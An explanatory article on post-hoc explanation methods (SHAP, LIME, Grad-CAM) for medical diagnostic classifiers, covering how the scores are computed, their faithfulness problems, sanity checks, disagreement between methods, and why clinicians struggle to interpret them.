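# Post-hoc explanations in medical diagnosis and why their users often cannot interpret them

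## What a diagnostic classifier does and who needs it explained

A diagnostic classifier is a program that takes data about a patient and returns a diagnosis or the probability of one. Developers build most classifiers by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs fit the records of many past patients with known diagnoses. The resulting function can be accurate but too complicated for anyone to follow, so the doctor receives its output without the reasons for it. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to supply reasons afterwards, usually with a second program that scores how much each piece of the patient's data mattered to the output. Clinicians and patients often cannot use those scores to reach a judgement about the patient or to notice that the classifier is wrong, partly because of what a classifier computes and partly because of what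 the people around it want to find out.

### From patient data to a diagnosis

A feature is an input to a model, such as a blood value, a word or a pixel. The model combines the features into a number between 0 and 1, which its users read as a probability. The patient counts as high risk if that number is at or above a threshold, and as low risk otherwise.

Heart-attack risk is a convenient example with tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. The UK's medical-device regulator, the MHRA, convened a working group of clinicians, regulators and data scientists, and Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, report what the group made of three models. The data covered 10,000 synthetic patients, modelled on British primary care records, with 22 variables such as age, smoking and chronic conditions. The simplest model, logistic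 regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a total z, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reader can examine each part of such a model separately. A history of angina multiplied the odds of a heart attack by about 53 (interval 39 to 75). If a patient's other features gave odds of 1 to 100, a history of angina would raise the odds to 53 to 100, and the probability from about 1% to about 35%. The group also looked at a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and a neural network, which passes the features through layers of weighted sums. Unlike the factor of 53 for angina, no single weight in the network corresponds to a fixed change in the odds.

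People choose the threshold according to how bad each kind of mistake is. If M measures how bad it is to miss a heart attack and F how bad a false alarm is, raising the alarm is worthwhile when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F / (F + M). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 10%. Two hospitals could run the same model on the same patient and reach opposite classifications because they weigh the mistakes differently, and an account of how the model reached its probability would not explain that difference.

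Alattal and colleagues report the performance of the three models using the following measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom a model flags, specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model clears, and precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

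| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Neural network | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The neural network's figures imply that about 130 in every 1,000 patients had a heart attack. The network would catch about 98 of them, miss 32, and raise about 130 false alarms among the rest, so more than half of its alarms would be wrong. A false alarm can still come with a high probability. The group examined two patients whom the network had classified as high risk with 97% confidence, and only one of them was high risk.

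A classifier handles images and text in the same steps, but their features are harder to read. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, give the probability that a skin lesion is cancerous as an example of what a doctor might receive. If a photograph of the lesion measures 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the classifier has 150,528 features, none of which means anything by itself. It might return a probability of 0.30 for melanoma, and a clinic with a threshold of 0.10 would send the patient for a biopsy.

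For text, suppose an emergency doctor writes "sudden breathlessness after a long flight, no leg swelling". Software splits the note into words and turns each into numbers, and the model returns 0.08 for a clot in the lung. Because this is above the threshold of 0.05, the software prompts the doctor to consider a scan. The doctor knows every word used as a feature, but a word's meaning depends on the words around it. For example, putting "no" before "swelling" turns evidence for a clot into evidence against one.

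### Black boxes, and explanations added afterwards

A black-box classifier is one whose internal computation people cannot follow. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model can be a black box either because its function is too complicated for any human to understand or because a company keeps it secret.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a prediction that a separate method produces after the prediction is made. Rudin describes the usual form as a second model that imitates most of the black box's behaviour. She argues that the imitation must be imperfect, because nobody would need the black box if a perfect imitation existed. An explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is therefore wrong the other 10%. Even when the two models agree, they may use different features. Rudin gives an example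 from criminal justice, where age and criminal record correlate with race. An explanation model could use race to reproduce the predictions of a re-arrest model that never used it.

Rudin's remedy is to use models that are interpretable by design, which others call glass-box models. Developers restrict the form of these models, for instance to a few features or short rules, so that people can trace a prediction through the model itself. Concept bottleneck models are one attempt at this. They first predict named clinical concepts and then derive the diagnosis from them.

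Rudin rejects the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. The heart-attack figures partly support her, since the neural network was the hardest model to read and also performed worst. But the random forest clearly beat logistic regression, and no doctor can trace a vote among many trees at the bedside. These results come from one task on synthetic data, so they are weak evidence either way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. For example, researchers had treated attention weights, which set how strongly a language model draws on each word, as readable reasons for its output, but later tests cast doubt on that.

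An explanation can also be global, describing how the model behaves across all patients, or local, explaining one prediction for one patient. Feature-importance scores such as SHAP values, and heatmaps that colour the influential regions of an image, are mostly used as local explanations. To produce a global one, Alattal and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much the neural network's sensitivity fell. Shuffling angina reduced it most, by 0.15, followed by age, by 0.105. Yet the model correctly put one 84-year-old in the low-risk group, because the patient had no history of angina, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) or diabetes. Someone who knew only the global ranking could easily have guessed that this patient was at high risk.

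### What a wrong diagnosis costs, and who answers for it

Diagnosis is safety-critical with or without AI, because errors can injure or kill. The OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* estimates that up to 15% of diagnoses are inaccurate, delayed or wrong, and that the direct cost of misdiagnosis, underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis is 17.5% of health spending. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and Schaffer, 2023) estimates that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables 795,000 adults a year in the United States. The estimate is rough, and earlier ones ranged from 40,000 to 4 million a year, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Report highlights public health impact of serious harms from diagnostic error*.

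A missed disease goes untreated, but false alarms also do harm. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a review of records from English general practices, points out that they can put people through unnecessary or harmful tests. The threshold therefore should not just be set as low as possible.

Clinicians also have limited time. Those in the MHRA group said that the local explanation plots would take significant time to interpret, though the data scientists had found the same plots simple. The decision also remains the clinician's. One of the 11 Dutch clinicians whom Röber and colleagues interviewed said that a doctor can trust a device and still have to answer for a decision that someone or something else came up with.

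Not everyone thinks that this calls for explanations. About a third of the interviewees who discussed trust said that it comes automatically once a device has passed testing and certification, much as doctors trust laboratory results without knowing how the equipment works. The objection is fair, but a doctor knows what a laboratory value measures and treats it as one finding among several. A classifier's output is already a conclusion, drawn largely from findings that the doctor also has. If the doctor knows something that is missing from the record, they face a problem that Rudin raises, which is that a black box makes it very hard to work out how much the extra fact should change the risk.

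### Who wants an explanation, and for what

*Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021), a case study of a system for classifying COVID-19 patients for intensive care, found that the development team, subject experts, decision makers and wider audience had different needs.

Developers want to debug and improve the model. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) observes that they share a technical vocabulary, so they can work with explanations that stay close to the model's inner workings. Clinicians want to check a prediction before deciding whether to act on it. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), which sorts the parties by their roles under the EU's AI Act, describes most clinicians as novice users of AI. It sets them the demanding goal of trusting the system when it is correct and their own judgement when it is not. Following the system's advice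 when it is wrong is called overreliance. Hospital management wants clinicians to accept the system it has bought.

The end-users of a classifier are the clinicians, nurses and patients who must act on its output. Patients rarely see that output, but they live with the result and have to consent to what follows. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) cites a definition of the clinician–patient relationship under which the physician must explain treatment options and obtain informed consent. A doctor who cannot give a reason for suspecting cancer will struggle to do that properly.

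Regulators audit models, and those in the MHRA group showed little interest in how a model reached a particular decision. They wanted global explanations, comparisons between models, and performance figures for subgroups of patients for whom a model might work badly.

One feature in the logistic regression shows how much these purposes differ. Living in the North East of England roughly doubled the odds of a heart attack, which made region the fifth most important feature. A developer would want to know whether region stands in for poverty, or perhaps for local record-keeping habits. A regulator would ask whether the model works equally well in other regions. The finding gives the clinician nothing to treat and doesn't help the patient understand her own heart.

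### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

*Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* describes the hypothetico-deductive model as one of the first attempts to capture clinical reasoning. In this model, clinicians form hypotheses while they still have little information, work out what each would imply, and investigate until they can accept or reject it. The diseases they are still considering make up the differential diagnosis. For example, a man's sudden chest pain could come from a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a tear in the aorta or acid reflux. If repeated tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, come back normal, a heart attack becomes very unlikely and the doctor considers the other causes. The procedure is Bayesian in principle, since each result updates an earlier probability, but *Transforming clinical reasoning* notes that clinicians typically use heuristics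 and established schemas and do not calculate the probabilities.

Experience shortens the process. Clinicians build up illness scripts, which *Clinical reasoning in pharmacy* describes as chunks of knowledge about the conditions that enable a disease, the fault itself and its consequences. Experts compare the key features of the candidate diseases, and in familiar cases they may recognise the pattern at once. Recognition seems to supplement hypothesis testing more than replace it. *Which Clinical Reasoning Models Are Used by Physiotherapists, Occupational Therapists*, a review of allied health professions, found pattern recognition in 19 studies, 16 of which also reported hypothesis testing.

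A clinician's reasons refer to symptoms and signs, whereas an image classifier works with pixels. Clinicians also compare diagnoses, because they need to know why a clot is more likely than a heart attack, and they exclude them, since a single normal test can nearly rule out a disease. A list of the influences on one probability supplies only part of this reasoning, even if every number in it is correct.

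### Faithful, understandable, persuasive, useful

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computed. It is understandable if its readers can tell what it means, persuasive if it convinces them, and useful if it helps them do their task better. Many researchers call persuasive explanations "plausible". People often confuse these properties, although an explanation can have one and lack the others. For example, a complete printout of a neural network's weights would be faithful, but nobody could understand it.

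An explanation that is persuasive but unfaithful to the model is dangerous. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that it may deceive users into believing that the model follows a rationale it does not follow. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found a similar problem in language models for clinical decision support by checking whether the concepts a model cited had actually driven its answer. Only 19.2% of 156 symptom concepts had, and the highest rate was 31.8%, for anatomical concepts. In one case the model cited the mother's substance use, which had no causal effect on the answer.

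An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a heatmap that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but the heatmap would never reflect how the classifier reached its output. Users also cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

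Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the features an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions, and still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is unattainable and would ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

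An explanation can also look plausible but be irrelevant to the task. For example, *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) requires explanations of breast density assessments from mammograms to focus on the dense tissue. An explanation that highlights peripheral areas may seem plausible in some contexts, but it does not help anyone assess density.

Researchers disagree about whether explanations should be convincing. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) counts plausibility among the clinical requirements, because a doctor can catch an error when the explanation clashes with medical knowledge. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical problem. That concern seems right when designers tune explanations to look convincing, because explanations of wrong predictions will then look convincing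 too, and the doctor loses this way of catching errors. But explanations of wrong predictions can look convincing even without tuning. The heart-attack network wrongly classified one patient as high risk with 97% confidence, and the local explanation listed an age above 75, atrial fibrillation, kidney disease, a past stroke and high weight. These are all clinically valid grounds for concern, so nothing in the list indicated that the prediction was wrong.

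## How feature-importance scores and heatmaps are computed

Lists of influences like the one for the wrongly flagged heart-attack patient usually come from methods that score how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. *Evaluating Explanatory Capabilities of Machine Learning Models in Medical Diagnostics* (Bobes-Bascarán, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of explainable AI in healthcare in which SHAP was by far the most common technique, followed by Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps. LIME is a slightly older alternative to SHAP. The three methods calculate different things, so their results can differ even for the same patient and model.

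### SHAP

SHAP borrows a rule from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who earn something together might divide it. The rule gives each player a Shapley value, which is the average amount that the player adds on joining a group of the others. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the earnings. The score of feature i is

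φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, S is a group of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of that group. The term v(S) is the model's expected output given only the patient's values for the features in S. The bracket on the right is the change in that output when feature i joins the group. The fraction (in which 3! means 3 × 2 × 1) weights this change by the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The symbol Σ_S adds up the weighted changes for every possible group. The score φ_i is thus the average change that feature i makes when the patient's features are revealed one at a time, taken over every possible order.

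Suppose a pneumonia model has two features, fever and low oxygen. It returns 0.10 for a patient with neither, 0.30 for fever alone, 0.40 for low oxygen alone and 0.80 for both. For a patient with both findings, revealing fever first adds 0.20, raising the output from 0.10 to 0.30. Revealing it second adds 0.40, raising the output from 0.40 to 0.80. Fever's score is the average of these two changes, 0.30. Low oxygen adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its score is 0.40. The two scores sum to 0.70, which is the rise from the reference value of 0.10 to the patient's 0.80.

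Lundberg and Lee call this last property local accuracy. They also require that an absent feature score zero and that scores be consistent, meaning that a feature's score should not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every group. They show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the result with a full proof. The theorem is a good argument for SHAP, but it only settles how to divide the output once someone has decided what the model should return when a feature is absent. There are several ways to decide this, and each gives different scores.

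Exact calculation is impractical with many features, because each extra feature doubles the number of groups. The 22 features of the heart-attack data form about 4.2 million groups. Software therefore approximates Shapley values. Most models also cannot run with missing values, so the software fills the gaps with values from reference patients. Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of the groups and estimates Shapley values by weighted linear regression. Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network.

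### What the scores leave out

In the pneumonia example, fever alone adds 0.20 and low oxygen alone adds 0.30, so a model that added both to the baseline would return 0.60 for a patient with both findings. The model returns 0.80. The extra 0.20 is an interaction, which arises only when the findings occur together. SHAP assigns half of it to each finding, and a reader cannot tell from the two scores that part of each comes from an interaction.

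A different model could return 0.10 for neither finding, 0.40 for fever alone, 0.50 for low oxygen alone and 0.80 for both. It has no interaction at all, yet its SHAP scores are also 0.30 and 0.40. Suppose the threshold for an alarm is 0.35 and the patient's oxygen returns to normal while the fever persists. The output of the first model falls to 0.30 and the alarm stops, while the output of the second falls to 0.40 and the alarm continues. A doctor who has only the scores cannot tell which of these will happen. (An abductive explanation, which lists findings that suffice for the decision, would differ between the two models.)

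The scores also depend on the choice of reference patient. If the reference were a patient with a fever and normal oxygen, as might be typical of a fever clinic, the starting value would be 0.30. Fever would then score 0 and low oxygen 0.50. Neither set of scores is wrong, because each compares the patient with a different reference.

In a simple linear model, too, a feature's score depends on the reference patients. Lundberg and Lee show that the score equals the feature's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. In the heart-attack regression, the factor of 53 for angina adds about 4.0 to the total z. If 10% of the reference patients had angina, a patient with angina would get a score of 4.0 × 0.9 = 3.6. If the hospital instead took its reference patients from a cardiology clinic where half had angina, the same model would give the same patient a score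 of 2.0.

The choice of reference is even less obvious for images. Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, used 200 randomly chosen image patches without tumour, so the scores measure a difference from healthy tissue. *Interpretable CRAM‑Enhanced Lightweight Dual‑Branch CNN for Real‑Time Breast Cancer Histopathology* replaced regions of the image with an average colour, so its scores measure a difference from a flat patch of colour, which would not appear in a real microscope image.

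Finally, the scores describe the model, not the disease. Paracetamol might lower the temperature of a patient with pneumonia, and with it the model's output, but it would not treat the infection causing the fever. A score also doesn't determine how the model would respond to a smaller change in temperature. For example, one model's output might jump by 0.30 when the temperature reaches 38 °C and stay flat above that, while another's might rise steadily by 0.15 per degree from 37 °C. Relative to a reference of 37 °C, a temperature of 39 °C scores 0.30 in both models. Cooling the patient to 38 °C would not change the first model's output but would lower the second's by 0.15.

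*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that common attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves. Oh still defends post-hoc methods as a source of scientific hypotheses, as long as researchers treat the explanations as approximations and test the hypotheses. That seems reasonable for a laboratory studying a biomarker, but a doctor diagnosing one patient usually can't run another experiment to check an explanation.

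### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain any classifier's output for one case by approximating the classifier near that case. LIME first divides the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a note or "superpixels" (patches of similar neighbouring pixels). It makes thousands of variants of the case by randomly deleting words or greying out patches, and runs the classifier on each one. It weights each variant by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME then uses these weights to fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs, allows only a limited number of parts into the model, and presents the model's coefficients as the explanation.

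Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME's output with a patient whom a classifier has diagnosed with flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The researchers suggest, without testing it on doctors, that a doctor could then make an informed decision about whether to trust the prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues had better evidence that LIME can help people who build models. They examined a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" came from the message headers and appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. A developer who sees this knows that the classifier will fail on other data. The medical equivalent would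 be a model that relies on patient ID numbers, a known case they mention.

LIME works poorly when one part of a case changes the meaning of another. For the earlier emergency note, "sudden breathlessness after a long flight, no leg swelling", the model returned a 0.08 probability of a clot. Suppose that deleting "no" raises the output to 0.20, because the note now reports swelling, and that deleting "swelling", alone or together with "no", gives 0.10. If LIME weighted these four versions equally, it would give "no" a coefficient of −0.06 and "swelling" a coefficient of +0.04. The explanation would list swelling as evidence for a clot in a patient who has no swelling. SHAP would produce the same two scores for the same reason.

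Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the small model fits and showing the user the result. In the example, the small model would return 0.11 for the original note, where the classifier returned 0.08. SHAP scores always add up to the prediction when calculated exactly, but LIME's coefficients need not. Lundberg and Lee say this is because LIME's designers chose its weights by rule of thumb.

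### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is for image classifiers, particularly convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each location. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and those in the last layers to larger structures. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last of these layers because its feature maps combine information about larger structures with some information about where they are.

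The method starts from the network's score y for one diagnosis, before the network converts it to a probability. It then calculates the gradient, meaning how much y would change if the number at position (i, j) in feature map A_k rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all Z positions gives the weight of the map:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

Grad-CAM multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds the maps together, and sets negative results to zero:

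heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k × A_k(i, j))

Suppose a network that classifies skin lesions has two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 for melanoma. Where the filters respond with 4 and 5, the heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. Where they respond with 1 and 6, the sum is −0.7, so Grad-CAM sets the heat to zero. Software then stretches the grid of heat values to the size of the image and colours it.

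Each step of Grad-CAM loses information. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last feature maps had 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covered 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph, which could easily be larger than the ragged edge of a small mole. Averaging the gradients can cancel out a filter that raises the melanoma score in one place and lowers it in another. The later variant HiResCAM avoids this cancellation by multiplying gradients and responses cell by cell. Grad-CAM++ uses more elaborate weights to pick up several objects in one image.

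Setting negative values to zero also removes the evidence against the diagnosis. Selvaraju and colleagues did this on purpose, because such regions probably belong to other categories and cluttered the maps. This works for finding the cat in a photograph of a cat and a dog, but a doctor choosing between melanoma and a harmless mole also wants to see what counted towards the mole, which the melanoma heatmap doesn't show. The colours can also mislead when maps are rescaled. Costa da Silva, for instance, rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, so the hottest region of a weak map looks as hot as that of a strong one.

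### When features carry the same information

Medical features overlap a great deal. Suppose a model uses creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The record also contains an estimate of kidney function that the laboratory calculated from creatinine, but the model does not use it. The model returns 0.10 for the reference patient and 0.50 for a patient with high creatinine.

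Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as a conditional expectation, which uses the available features to predict the missing ones. Anyone who has the estimate can work out the creatinine, so v is 0.50 with either feature alone. Each feature adds 0.40 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets a score of 0.20, and the estimate receives half the credit even though the model did not use it in its computation.

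Lundberg and Lee also allow an approximation that simplifies the calculation by treating the features as independent. The software then fills in missing creatinine values from the reference patients, regardless of the kidney estimate. Creatinine gets the full 0.40 and the estimate gets 0, which matches what the model did. But the software has to run the model on patients who could not exist, with failing kidneys and normal creatinine. If a model uses both features, its outputs for such patients could be almost anything, because its training data included nobody like them.

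Researchers have not settled on one of these approaches. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), which adapted SHAP to models made of decision trees, uses conditional dependence, while common sampling methods assume that features are independent. Two charts labeled SHAP may therefore be computed differently, and only a careful reader would find out how each was made.

Overlap between features also changes the ranking. If four markers of inflammation share a contribution of 0.40 equally, each scores 0.10, and age ranks first with a score of 0.15. A doctor reading the chart would conclude that age mattered most to the model, although the inflammation markers together contributed more than twice as much.

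### Different runs and different methods

LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP use randomly chosen variants, so running them again on the same patient can change the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this because distant variants get little weight. However, Bobes-Bascarán and colleagues summarise several later studies in which the results of LIME and SHAP varied between runs, and report that the settings for creating variants can greatly influence the explanation. Graziani, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues write that LIME with default settings is not enough to produce stable and understandable explanations of pathology images. They improved LIME by using annotations of cell nuclei.

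More samples reduce the random variation but take longer to compute. Costa da Silva ran 10,000 variants per image and averaged LIME over three ways of dividing it into patches, which took 31.7 seconds for one small tissue patch. A whole slide has 10,000 to 50,000 such tissue patches, so explaining all of them would take between 87 and 440 hours on one graphics processor. More samples also can't determine the right size for LIME's patches or the right value of σ. Grad-CAM avoids the random variation because it always produces the same map for the same network and image.

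Different methods can also explain the same prediction differently. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) named this problem and reported that 84% of the data scientists interviewed ran into it in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) points out that practitioners then have little evidence about which explanation to trust, if any. It proposes training models so that the methods agree more. This would reduce confusion somewhat, but two methods that agree can both be wrong.

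Costa da Silva measured the disagreement using small images of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients. Three neural networks classified the images as containing tumour or not, and five methods produced heatmaps. The study compared the heatmaps with pathologists' tumour outlines on 2,847 images, using intersection over union (IoU), the area marked by both divided by the area marked by either. It also measured faithfulness by replacing the highest-ranked pixels step by step with the image's average value and averaging the drop in predicted probability.

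| Method | Overlap with pathologists (IoU, best network) | Faithfulness (average drop, three networks) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, averaged | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME, square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The method that best matched the pathologists therefore differed from the one that best matched the network. Costa da Silva also compared the maps in pairs using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It ranged from 0.52 for Grad-CAM and square-grid LIME to 0.71 for Grad-CAM++ and averaged LIME. If two maps mark equally large regions, a Dice of 0.52 means that about half of each region lies inside the other. The maps broadly marked the same tissue but differed considerably in its extent. *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis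 Face Trade-Offs* (2026), Yesil Science's news report on the study, overstates this difference when it says that the tools "cannot agree on what matters most".

Costa da Silva treats agreement between methods as a sign that the highlighted regions drove the decision, and proposes showing pathologists the regions that at least two methods flag. Networks with better classification performance also had heatmaps closer to the pathologists' outlines, with a correlation of 0.81, which the study takes as indirect evidence that the networks learned relevant features. But with only three networks, the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison with pathologists also covered only tumour images that the networks had classified correctly, so it doesn't show what the heatmaps look like when a network is wrong.

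### Heatmaps that survive a scrambled model

A heatmap that explains a model should change if the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two ways. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the image, until nothing the network had learned remained. The second shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them, so that it could do no better than chance on new images. If a method gives the same heatmap for a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses as for one trained on the real diagnoses, the heatmap cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

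Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation, which traces gradients back to individual pixels and discards negative values along the way, failed them. Its heatmaps did not change however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. The researchers also found the heatmaps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. An outline of the object looks like a sensible explanation because people expect the object to matter.

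Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two kinds of map together, also failed. Selvaraju and colleagues introduced it in the original Grad-CAM paper to get sharper images, and found that it helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. These findings are hard to reconcile, though comparing two trained networks is a different task from noticing that a network has random weights.

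*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of these checks depends on the task. If an image contains a single object, heatmaps for a trained network and a random one may both outline it because there is nothing else to outline. The researchers therefore built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the check on these images, highlighting the right object for the trained network and producing a visibly different map for the random one. This shows that its maps can depend on the model, but for a chest X-ray with one obvious shadow, they might still look the same for both networks.

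### Models built to mislead

The failures described so far are accidental, but developers could also produce misleading explanations on purpose. Bobes-Bascarán and colleagues describe how Dimanov and colleagues modified trained models so that many popular methods reported different feature importances, with little change in accuracy. They concluded that such explanations cannot reliably indicate whether a model is fair. In principle, a company could sell a risk model that relies on a patient's ethnicity but whose charts show a negligible score for ethnicity.

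Sampling methods can also be manipulated, because they run the model on artificial cases. A patient with half the blood results swapped for someone else's often looks unlike any real patient. A developer could add a component that recognises such cases and switches to a harmless formula, which LIME or SHAP would then explain instead of the model used on real patients. This matters more to a regulator auditing a product than to a doctor using one, since hospitals have little reason to deceive their own staff. For the regulator, an explanation from the vendor is not independent evidence about the vendor's model.

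### Testing faithfulness on medical images

Costa da Silva's test of faithfulness is a deletion test. An insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the most important regions first. Both tests need something to fill the missing regions, which raises the problem of the reference again.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how the method of deleting image patches affects heatmap scores. They used breast MRI scans and a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and passes information between them. They scored each heatmap method by the model's average confidence during deletion, where lower is better. When they painted the deleted patches black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and deleting patches in random order scored 0.355, so the heatmap seemed barely better than random deletion. When they instead blocked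 the patches inside the network, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random order scored 0.512. The black squares probably disrupted the network wherever they were, because it had seen nothing like them in training.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the masking. Their figures support a weaker claim, because Grad-CAM and a method called Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places under every kind of masking, and only their order changed. The kind of masking did greatly affect whether the test could distinguish a good heatmap from a random one. The classifier was also right only 57% of the time, so it is unclear whether the ranking would hold for a more accurate one. Costa da Silva replaced pixels with the image average, and SHAP's narrow lead in that study might disappear with a different replacement. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in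 Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends comparing several heatmap methods on the same model and checking that the results hold across hospitals and scanners. These studies all concern images, so their results do not show how faithful a SHAP chart of blood values is.

Many researchers skip such tests and ask an expert whether the heatmap looks right. *ViTCNN*, which presents a classifier for cervical and breast images, reports that an expert checked some of the heatmaps against known pathology and says this demonstrates that the model relies on clinically meaningful regions. The expert's approval shows that the heatmaps are plausible, but it doesn't show that they are faithful to how the model classifies the images.

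In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) measured localization and faithfulness on 3,064 brain MRI images from 233 patients with one of three types of tumour. They compared an ordinary network with one trained to give consistent Grad-CAM heatmaps when the image was cropped or flipped. The extra training moved the heatmaps towards the tumour. The hottest pixel lay inside the tumour in 36% of images, up from 27%, and the share of the total heat inside it rose from 11% to 18%. The results for faithfulness were mixed. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third test that removed whole regions gave 0.57 for both networks.

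The results are most striking for pituitary tumours. Both networks classified over 94% of them correctly, yet the hottest pixel was inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Earlier research had found that clues such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of scan slice are enough to predict the type of tumour in this dataset, without looking at the tumour itself. If the networks used those clues, a faithful heatmap should highlight areas outside the tumour, though a pathologist or radiologist might dismiss it as broken. A heatmap that highlighted the tumour instead would hide the networks' reliance on those clues.

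## What clinicians and patients fail to get from the scores

Readers may be unable to use a SHAP chart even when it is faithful to the model and the same on every run. Researchers have studied this mostly by interviewing clinicians, often 10 to 15 per study, or by asking them to rate charts on a scale. They have much less often tested whether readers know what the numbers mean. The evidence therefore shows fairly well where readers get stuck but is a poor guide to how often this happens in hospitals.

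### Unfamiliar units and axes

A doctor who reads that a patient's potassium is 5.9 mmol/L knows the unit and knows that the value is high. SHAP scores have no standard unit. In the heart-attack regression, a score of 3.6 for angina is in units of z, the total that the model converts into a probability. Software can also compute scores for the probability itself, and then a score of 0.30 means 30 percentage points.

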